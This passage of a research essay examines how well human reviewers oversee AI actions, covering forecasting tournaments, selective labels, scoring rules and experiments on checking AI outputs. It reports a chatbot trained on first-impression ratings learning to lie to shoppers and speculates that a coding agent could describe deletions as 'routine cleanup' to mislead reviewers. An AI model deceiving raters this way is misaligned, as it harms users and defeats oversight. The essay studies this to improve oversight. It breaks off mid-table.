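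Judgements that Lewis Goldberg analysed in 1970 help explain why. Twenty-nine psychologists had tried to tell from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's answers to approximate how much weight that person gave each score. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan later compared other formulas on the same problem.

| Method | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
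|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula imitating each psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula giving every score equal weight | 0.34 |
| Formula with weights fitted to actual diagnoses | 0.46 |

The imitations had no information that the psychologists lacked. They did better only because they weighted the scores the same way every time, while a person might give a score more weight in the morning than in the afternoon. Weighting all the scores equally did slightly better still, so the psychologists' sense of which scores mattered helped little. The largest gain came from learning the weights from known diagnoses.

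Replacing "Approve?" with "How likely is harm?" doesn't fix any of these weaknesses. The psychologists were already trying to work out a fact, not deciding whether to approve something. Their inconsistency and poor weighting came from how they combined the evidence. Training and feedback might improve that, and forecasting tournaments have tested whether they do.

Another remedy is to ask experts only to rate separate features of a case, and to combine their ratings with a formula. In a study published in 1972, Hillel Einhorn had pathologists examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated several features of each sample and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

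For a coding agent, this would mean asking the reviewer whether the command deletes anything, whether a backup exists and whether the user asked for the deletion, then using a formula to calculate the probability. These questions are closer to the factual questions about dogs and meals than to a prediction question. This approach also requires a record of which commands did damage, including some that reviewers would have blocked.

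Formulas can fail too. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A formula fitted to one hospital's patients, or to last year's coding agents, may not work for another hospital's patients or for newer agents.

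People can also know something that a formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula confidently predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but he has just broken his leg. A reviewer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of someone's thesis has this kind of information and should be able to stop the command. But people think they have such information more often than they do, as most of the bail judges did when they overrode the algorithm.

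## Forecasting tournaments: what makes predictions accurate

Clinicians make predictions as part of their job, yet they tend to be less accurate than formulas, so getting good forecasts from reviewers requires knowing what improves forecasting. The best evidence comes from a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments in which it randomly assigned its forecasters to work in different ways.

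### How the tournament worked

Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. They gave each answer as a percentage, which they could change as often as they liked until the question closed. There were 100 to 150 questions a year. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analyzes all four years, covering 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions.

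The project used the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". A yes-or-no forecast therefore scores twice what it would under the formula given earlier. Someone who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.50. The project averaged scores over every day a question was open, so being right early improved a forecaster's score.

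Forecasters had to have a bachelor's degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before entering. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describe them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. In the first two years, they earned $150 to $350 a year for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and leader boards displayed the best scores.

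### Training, teams and the best forecasters

The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that among people who forecast alone, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% lower than untrained ones, depending on the year.

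That comparison includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions. In the first year, trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones, so training may have affected who was counted. But Mellers and colleagues found a benefit from training that year across nearly 1,600 forecasters without that restriction, so the restriction is unlikely to explain the result.

The project also randomly assigned some people to teams, which shared news and argued about forecasts on a website. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

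| Group | How people joined it | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | Mostly random | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | Mostly random | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | Mostly random | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | Mostly random | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| "Superforecasters" | Top 2% of the first year | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teams did better than individuals throughout. Training made little difference to team members in the first and last weeks. Some of the benefit of teams may come from the extra training members received in how to explain and criticise forecasts, rather than from discussion.

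The superforecasters did best by far, but this part of the study had no control group. The project put all 60 of the most accurate people from the first year into five elite teams, so their scores combine the effect of talent with the effect of working alongside other talented people. To separate the two, the project would have had to leave a random half of the 60 in ordinary teams.

People who come top in one year usually do somewhat worse the next, because part of their success was luck, but the superforecasters didn't. Mellers and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence of skill, though working in elite teams could have offset some of this decline. The superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in regular teams. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, describes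 the winning strategy as picking out the top performers each year, which has more to do with selecting people than with how they were asked the questions.

The project also didn't test the effect of keeping score, because everyone could see their scores. Chang and colleagues found that people who had spent a year in the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, so a year of seeing scores evidently doesn't guarantee improvement.

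The tournament results help explain how to make forecasts better. They can't show that forecasting is better than deciding, because every group in these comparisons made predictions and none approved or rejected anything.

### How precise the percentages were

To test whether the extra detail in a percentage is meaningful, Friedman and colleagues rounded the tournament's forecasts and measured how much worse the scores became. With two categories, for example, forecasts below 50% became 25% and those above 50% became 75%.

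| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 15% worse | 6% worse | 0.5% worse |
| All | 31% worse | 12% worse | 2% worse |
| Superforecasters | 562% worse | 236% worse | 40% worse |

The superforecasters' figures look very large partly because their errors were small before rounding. By the formula used in earlier sections, a 2% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much, though neither error is large. The median losses were lower, at 142%, 55% and 10%.

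Most forecasts were fairly coarse, and about three-quarters were multiples of five. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal categories, and the researchers' regression implies about four for a typical forecaster outside that group. These numbers partly reflect how many forecasts each person made, since small losses in accuracy are easier to detect in a longer record.

This is a problem for a rule that rejects actions above a 5% risk, because the lowest of 11 equal categories runs from 0% to 9% and includes both a 3% risk and an 8% risk. Friedman and colleagues also looked separately at forecasts of 14% or less. Rounding them all to about 7% made the superforecasters' median score 32% worse, but slightly improved the median for forecasters as a whole. So on a typical question, most people's distinctions between small risks did not make their forecasts more accurate.

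The project asked everyone for percentages, and the researchers rounded them afterwards. The results therefore show that the percentages contained information, but they don't show that asking for a percentage makes people think harder. A worse score also doesn't always mean a worse decision. For example, a rule with a 5% threshold rejects an action whether the forecast is 40% or 50%.

### A reviewer with ten seconds

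In the fourth year, forecasters reported spending about four hours a week on the tournament and made about 145 forecasts each over nine months. That comes to roughly an hour per forecast, compared with a median of ten seconds in the re-arrest experiment. Reviewers of AI actions may lack this much time, as well as other conditions that contributed to the project's results.

| Condition | In the tournament | On a permission prompt |
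|---|---|---|
| A clear question | IARPA required wording precise enough to judge the outcome | "Data the user wants" is vague, but "any file outside the build folder" is clear |
| A known outcome | Every scored question got an answer, whatever people had forecast | A blocked command has no outcome |
| Scores | Everyone saw their own | Possible, but if 2% of actions are harmful, a reviewer meets about two in every 100 |
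| Time to update | Months | None, once the command has run |
| Able and willing people | Graduates who volunteered | Whoever happens to be using the agent |

The reviewer's one advantage is that the outcome comes soon. Tournament forecasts became much more accurate as the closing date approached, and many commands show their effects within seconds of running. An organisation could also reserve forecasts for a few important actions, such as changing a live customer database, and give reviewers an hour for each.

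The training would be the easiest part to copy. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts were more accurate when people said they had compared the event with similar past ones, though people may do this mainly when good comparisons exist. For a permission prompt, a reviewer would consider how often similar commands have done damage. To know that, the organisation needs a record that includes the commands its reviewers rejected.

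### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 AI actions, approves 90 and rejects 10. One of the approved actions turns out to be harmful. Nobody learns whether the 10 rejected actions would have been harmful.

If none of the 10 rejected actions was harmful, the reviewer missed the only harmful action and raised 10 false alarms. If all 10 were harmful, the reviewer caught 10 of 11 harmful actions and raised no false alarms. The record is the same in both cases, so the hit rate could be anything from 0% to 91%, an example of the selective labels problem.

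Asking for probabilities doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the reviewer gave each rejected action a 30% chance of harm and each approved one 1%, and three of the rejected actions would have done harm. A colleague answers "1%" for all 100 actions without reading them. The table shows both scores under the formula from earlier sections, where lower is better.

| What the organisation does with the 10 rejected actions | Careful reviewer | Colleague who didn't read |
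|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Counts them as harmless, because nothing happened | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Scores them by what would have happened | 0.031 | 0.039 |

Leaving out the rejected actions makes the two reviewers look equally good, and counting them as harmless makes the careful reviewer look overcautious. Only the last row ranks the reviewers correctly, and it requires information that the organisation doesn't have.

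Other fields have the same difficulty. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias in medicine, where doctors can misjudge how accurate a first test is because they do the definitive test only on patients who already look ill. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that lenders misjudge an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when they check it only on applicants they approved. The error can also reinforce itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a model that learns only from cases it accepted, all of which turned out well, and so becomes as extreme as its settings allow.

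Statisticians can sometimes estimate what would have happened in rejected cases by comparing them with similar approved ones. This fails when the reviewer knew something that isn't in the record, for example that a folder held the only copy of a thesis. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. The comparison also fails if reviewers always reject a certain kind of case, because there are no approved cases of that kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common, since the cases people find easiest to reject never enter the outcome data.

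Asking reviewers about facts that can be checked even after a rejection can avoid part of the problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that come about only if the case is approved. If an agent claims that a folder contains only temporary files, someone can check that claim after rejecting the command to delete them, but they can't check whether the user would have missed the files.

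### Four ways to fill the gap

An organisation can plant test cases with known answers, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Of the four remedies, only this one provides a correct answer for every case it covers. But it measures only how well reviewers spot dangers the testers thought of, and it changes the base rate. Adding 50 planted dangers to 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful, raises the harmful share from 2% to 6.7%. Reviewers who are well calibrated on the mixture will overestimate the risk of real actions unless the organisation adjusts their answers.

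Another option is to run rejected commands in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system. This can show within minutes which files a command would have deleted, but not how a customer would have reacted to an email. Copying a large system also takes time and computing power. And if the organisation can run a command safely before anyone decides, it could show the reviewer the result and might not need a forecast at all.

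The organisation could also let a random share of rejected actions go ahead to learn their outcomes, but this adds little expected loss only for actions that look nearly harmless. Using the earlier values of 19 for a harmful action and 1 for a needless rejection, approving an action with a 6% risk has an expected loss of 1.14, compared with 0.94 for rejecting it, a difference of 0.20. For an action with a 60% risk, the difference is 11. These figures also rely on the reviewer's forecasts, which the organisation is trying to check.

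Even the easier version of this experiment needs many trials. If the true risk is 6%, 100 such trials will usually produce between 2 and 11 harmful outcomes, which is too wide a range to tell whether the reviewer should have said 4% or 9%. The riskiest rejects also remain untested, and the users whose files are at stake may not agree to the experiment.

Finally, an expert with more time can judge the rejected actions later. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgments in this way for patients whose neurological recovery nobody could observe. It treats the experts' opinions as imperfect but clinically meaningful guesses, and evaluates these patients separately from those whose outcome is certain. An expert's later judgment of a rejected AI action would likewise be a second opinion, not an observed outcome.

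Auditing every case would be expensive. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies systems in which an AI states its confidence in each answer and a person checks only some of the answers. An organisation that audited only low-confidence cases would recreate the original gap among the high-confidence ones, so it should also audit some cases chosen at random.

### When the forecast decides what happens

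Tournament forecasters who predicted whether Berlusconi would resign had no realistic way to influence the outcome. But when a reviewer's forecast determines whether a command runs, it also determines whether anyone will check the forecast. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that forecasters in this position can sometimes do better by reporting a forecast they don't believe.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains their argument with an example. A manager will choose whichever of two actions the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. The true chances of success are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses the first, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses the second. Its outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score improves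 to 0.19, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries the first action.

With permission prompts, the direction of the distortion depends on how the organisation uses the scores. Suppose it ranks reviewers by their average error on approved actions. A reviewer who thinks a command has a 4% chance of harm can expect an error of 0.038 if it runs, far more than for an almost certainly safe command. The reviewer can keep the command out of the average by reporting 6% instead, which is high enough to get it blocked.

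If reviewers instead earn points for every scored forecast, they have a reason to get more commands approved. A reviewer who believes the risk is 20% earns nothing by saying so, because the command never runs. Saying "4%" gets it approved and earns an average of 0.81 points out of 1.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that scoring can make honesty the best strategy if every action has some chance of being taken and unlikely actions count for more. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect any. For a reviewer, if a rejected command had a one-in-50 chance of running and did run, its result would count 50 times in the reviewer's score. But the organisation would sometimes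 have to run commands it believed to be dangerous, and a single unlucky result could ruin a good reviewer's score.

Chen and colleagues also show that the random choices become unnecessary if the decision maker asks a single expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast, which favours approve/reject review. Suppose a reviewer gains 1 point for approving a harmless action, loses 19 for approving a harmful one, and gets 0 for rejecting anything. Approving then raises the reviewer's expected score only if the risk of harm is below 5%, which is the right threshold. Because every rejection scores 0, the organisation never needs to know what a rejected action would have done. But it still can't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer caught, and it has to assign a value to each outcome in advance.

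Hudson's solution keeps the forecasts but has two forecasters judge the same actions, and scores each on their own accuracy minus the other's. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the manager toward a predictable action, because that makes the task easier for both. The method worked when Hudson used it to train AI models in a simple simulated environment. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which human reviewers often won't. Having two reviewers judge every action would also double the work.

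### Choosing what to predict

Honest forecasts can still mislead if they answer the wrong question. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace an old software system.

| Outcome | Value to the company | Chance with old system | Chance with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
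| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If the company asks about all four outcomes, the old system is slightly better, with an average value of 7.60 compared with 7.45. If it asks only about "failure" and assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, the old system appears to be worth 7.10 and the new one 7.83. The company then makes the wrong choice even though every forecast was accurate. Asking whether a command will cause "harm" can similarly hide the difference between minor and major harm.

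A forecaster may know which distinctions matter, but Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably motivate a single forecaster to reveal them. The simplest description is sometimes enough, and the person deciding can't tell when it isn't. With two forecasters, the first proposes a short list of outcomes, and the second may split any of them further. If the split changes the decision, the second gains and the first loses. The first therefore does best by proposing the shortest list for which no further split would change the decision.

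The researchers tried the idea on computer code. One AI model proposed tests, and a weaker model acted as judge, choosing between two programs using only the test results. When asked for tests without further instructions, Claude Opus 5 proposed nearly 14 on average. Strongly worded requests for brevity cut this to just under two but made the judge less accurate. Telling Opus to act as if it were being scored by the new rules gave a better combination of accuracy and brevity than the ordinary prompts did. The experiment had no second model challenging the list of tests and no human judge.

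In an equivalent setup for someone reviewing `python3 setup.py`, one model would propose asking about lost files, and another would add "Will it upload a password?" if the answer would change the reviewer's decision. This could make a prediction question more useful, but listing the same two risks could also make an "Approve?" prompt more useful.

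## Reviewing AI answers: predicting errors, behaviour and later usefulness

A search in December 2026 found no direct test of the proposal, which would randomly assign people reviewing AI outputs either to predict or to approve, then score both groups against known outcomes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* has the right setting and measures decision time, workload and how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, but it varied only the display, not the question reviewers were asked. In the closest tests, people judged whether an AI's answer was right, what an AI would do, or how useful its advice was.

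### Checking an AI's figures

When an AI output is a statement of fact, approving it and predicting that it is right are almost the same task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this kind of review with 2,784 people. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The researchers wrote the "AI" values so they could choose the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong "AI" value.

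Half of the participants could flag a value as wrong with a click, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type accepted more wrong values but flagged fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

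The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to reject a value, without changing how well they told right values from wrong ones. *Bias in the Loop* (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026) emphasises the missed errors. But with four wrong values for every three right ones, a two-point rise in accuracy means that the false-alarm rate fell by roughly five points or more. Whether fewer false alarms justify more missed errors depends on how much worse it is to publish a wrong figure than to check a right one twice.

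Only one of the two answers required the typing, so people could avoid it by choosing the other. If high predictions led to extra paperwork, reviewers would face the same temptation, and some would probably write "4%" to stay below a 5% threshold.

The experiment doesn't show what happens when every answer takes more effort, but it gives little reason to expect slower review to be better. The time participants spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04), and they averaged 55 seconds per table whether their answer was right or wrong.

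Some errors were also impossible to fix by changing the wording. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of values that did not fit the definitions in the instructions, although the definitions were printed at the bottom of every screen.

Paying participants for accuracy made no meaningful difference. The bonus was £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, and only the most accurate 10% received it, so many participants may have thought it wasn't worth pursuing. Incentives had more effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where rewarding accuracy led people to rely on an AI less and overrule it more often.

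People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts because they accepted fewer wrong values. But more than half of the scored values were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. They also flagged more correct values, so they might have done worse than the enthusiasts if only 2% of the values had been wrong.

### Probabilities from people who have seen the AI's answer

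Giving a probability doesn't stop people from being swayed by the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how likely they thought their answer was to be right, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, a language model from 2023, and then stated a new probability. They knew the model was usually right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

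The discussions raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. On average, the probability they gave the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose less when the model was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes.

The published figures imply that participants agreed with about 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. They overturned 72 wrong answers but also about 100 right ones, so they did worse than the model. In at least 20 of the 72 successes, the model had supported the right answer during the discussion. Participants would have been more accurate here if they had always deferred to the model, but a reviewer who always defers provides no oversight.

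Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. They moved less toward the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, but their overall gain in accuracy was not significantly larger. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their probabilities had a worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329). Either form of review could therefore be preferable, depending on the measure.

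Everyone in this experiment gave probabilities, so it can't show whether people who only approve or reject would defer more. But recording their own probability first was not enough to prevent deference. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had participants check GPT-4's answers by researching them online. The participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong.

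*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same tendency to benefit only when the model was right.

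Access to AI advice also nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, even though the advice was usually wrong. A percentage gives reviewers another way to express doubt, but they may not use it just after reading a fluent answer.

Graded answers can still be useful. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts scored how far they agreed with an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. If a score of 2 or lower counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings (*d′* of about 1.1). They caught 29% of errors two points off and 55% of those four points off.

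The experts could then revise their own ratings of the videos. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. *EduPanel* interprets this as people recognising a problem without acting on it. But an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change their own rating, so leaving it unchanged may have been correct. The result suggests that an organisation looking for AI errors should use the agreement scores directly, because the revisions would reveal very little.

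### Predicting what the AI will do

A reviewer could also try to predict the AI's behaviour. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether findings from this kind of prediction apply to real decisions. In the study, a simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain percentage, and it was right about 75% of the time.

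In one experiment, 183 people saw photos of 24 plates, along with the true fat content and an explanation of the AI's reasoning. They answered the question "What will the AI decide?" In another experiment, people had to judge the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation and explanation. Both experiments used two kinds of explanation. One kind showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

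People who predicted the AI's answer trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred ingredient lists. But the people making their own decisions were better at recognising the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. A company that chose its explanations by asking people to predict the AI would have picked the more useful kind for the wrong reason, because it could not tell from people's trust or preference which kind helped them decide.

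Buçinca and colleagues argue that people have to pay attention to an AI to predict its answers, but can ignore it when making a decision. This partly supports prediction questions, because organisations want their reviewers to pay more attention. But prediction directs that attention to the AI's habits, and someone can correctly predict that an AI will call a plate fatty without knowing whether it is. The experiments can't show which task made people more accurate, because only the predictors knew the fat content.

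Predicting whether an AI will succeed is closer to oversight. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Human control redressed*, using 119 students and a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students first played 30 rounds. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of 40 recorded landings, half by an AI and half by a person, and predicted whether each would succeed. The researchers chose the recordings so that the AI and the person each succeeded 60% of the time.

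The table shows the results for students who knew who was flying. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, with a failed landing as the bad case.

| | AI's landings | Person's landings |
|---|---|---|
| Successes predicted correctly | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failures predicted correctly | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| All predictions correct | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Someone who predicted success every time would have been right on 60% of the AI's landings, slightly more often than the students. The students could partly tell the AI's failures from its successes, but they predicted failure too often to benefit from it.

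Results were similar when students didn't know whether a person or the AI was flying, so the difficulty came from how the AI flew rather than from their beliefs about AI. People usually steadied the ship above the landing area and then descended. The AI tended to land outside the flags and then slide between them, which must have looked as if it was failing.

The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI, and they rated their own accuracy about the same for both pilots. Better players were no better at predicting, though they thought they were. This is a problem for an organisation that picks reviewers by their skill at the job the AI has taken over, although the game was new to the students and they had only 30 rounds of practice.

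These two experiments are now mainly of historical interest. One used a simulated AI and the other a small game-playing network, whereas reviewers in 2026 oversee agents that write and run software. Recent experiments have mostly tested whether people notice faults in an agent's work. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy that Kandul and colleagues found has also appeared in these experiments.

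*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. The share of defects they found varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. If they had instead stated the chance that the code was faulty, they would probably have given similar numbers for tasks they had checked well and tasks they hadn't, so no threshold could have separated the two.

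A clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

It is also unclear whether adding questions makes reviewers more accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts meant to make people think harder while reviewing an AI's plans and drafts. Reviewers whose prompts dealt with assumptions seemed more accurate, but the advantage was not uniform once the analysis allowed for differences between participants. A prediction question also prompts people to think harder, so this result is a modest reason not to expect it to help everyone.

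### Predicting whether advice will prove useful

Companies also use human judgements to train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so a person who rates it straight away has to guess how useful it will be.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this guess is a weak point because the AI can influence it. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. In the researchers' scoring system, buying nothing is worth 0, buying an unsuitable set is worth −1, and buying the cheapest suitable set is worth 1. If the chatbot is honest, the shopper buys nothing and ends up with 0. If it falsely claims that a set has 8K resolution, and the shopper is 90% convinced, the purchase looks as if it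 is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

It is actually worth −1. Training on the shopper's guess would therefore reward the lie, and a more convincing lie would earn a larger reward.

The proposed remedy is to show raters a simulated outcome before they judge the advice. A second model simulates what would happen after the purchase without seeing what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the outcome sound better. The simulation can still be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so they don't reward the chatbot for misleading raters.

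In the training experiments, a language model, not a person, played the shopper and rated the advice, either immediately or after a simulated outcome. When the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, the ratings rose while the true value of the purchases fell.

Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Participants tried to buy an item that met a stated requirement, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item was suitable, and all participants rated the chatbot again.

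| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Average true value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, although one gave much worse advice. Its first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of what people bought. This is strong evidence against trusting people's foresight about an AI trained on their first impressions.

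Participants rated their satisfaction and never estimated the chance that the item would be suitable, so this result is not evidence that approving or rejecting works better than predicting. Someone who clicks "Approve" also relies on a guess about the outcome, and the AI can influence that guess in the same way. Explicit forecasts would at least have let the company notice if shoppers said "90%" about items that were suitable only a third of the time.

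A coding agent could learn the same trick if its maker trained it on reviewers' forecasts. It could describe a deletion as "routine cleanup", which would lower the predicted risk without changing what the command does. Showing reviewers the result of a trial run in a sandbox would avoid this, as long as the agent had no control over the report. Reviewers would then observe the result instead of predicting it, an approach that also worked better for the AI approver that had to tell dangerous `make` commands from safe ones.

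### Collecting separate judgements

Another way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to collect it before the AI can affect it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a method called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides.

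When everyone's errors are independent, a short formula gives the accuracy of this method. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, the final answer is right with probability

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the result is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%.

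The researchers tested the method by recombining answers from ten existing datasets, which held more than 41,000 judgements of skin lesions, fake videos, news headlines and other material. From one of these, Fogliato's re-arrest experiment, they used the yes-or-no answers of people who had responded before seeing the risk score. On average, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was more accurate in all ten datasets, though the smallest difference was only 0.2 points.

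The advantage came from cases where people and the AI disagreed:

| | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with the AI when it was wrong | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who got advice after answering | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Tiebreaker who hadn't seen the AI's answer | 71% | 53% | 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues blame the poor results of advice on people's inability to tell right advice from wrong and their reluctance to change their minds. The *d′* values in the last column, calculated from the other two columns, suggest that reluctance explains most of the gap. Tiebreakers were hardly better at telling when the AI was right, but they sided with it much more often, which helped because it was right 77% of the time overall.

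For oversight, agreeing with the AI more often can be a drawback. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. Out of 1,000 cases like these, the tree would reject about 80 fewer correct AI answers but accept about 27 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is less than three times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

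The method also needs competent tiebreakers. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier and the testers disagreed about 806 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (77%), each of which would have needed a second tester. If the second testers had been as likely to approve as the first, the tree would have caught about 23% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. In the ten datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker.

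These people answered yes or no and did not forecast harm, so the gain came from keeping the judgements separate rather than from changing the question. An organisation could do both by first collecting a reviewer's probability and then using a formula to weigh it against the AI's. A fact-checking experiment suggests how much that might add.

### How much a formula gains from people's probabilities

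In an online experiment for *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) showed people statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. Participants used a slider to give the probability that each statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as "true". They could search the web and were paid most if they reported what they believed. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access in the experiment, gave its own probability, which the researchers had calibrated.

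In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI alone (73.3%), but on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI.

The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work and tested them on a new group of people. The last row comes from a separate calculation that used data from both stages.

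| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
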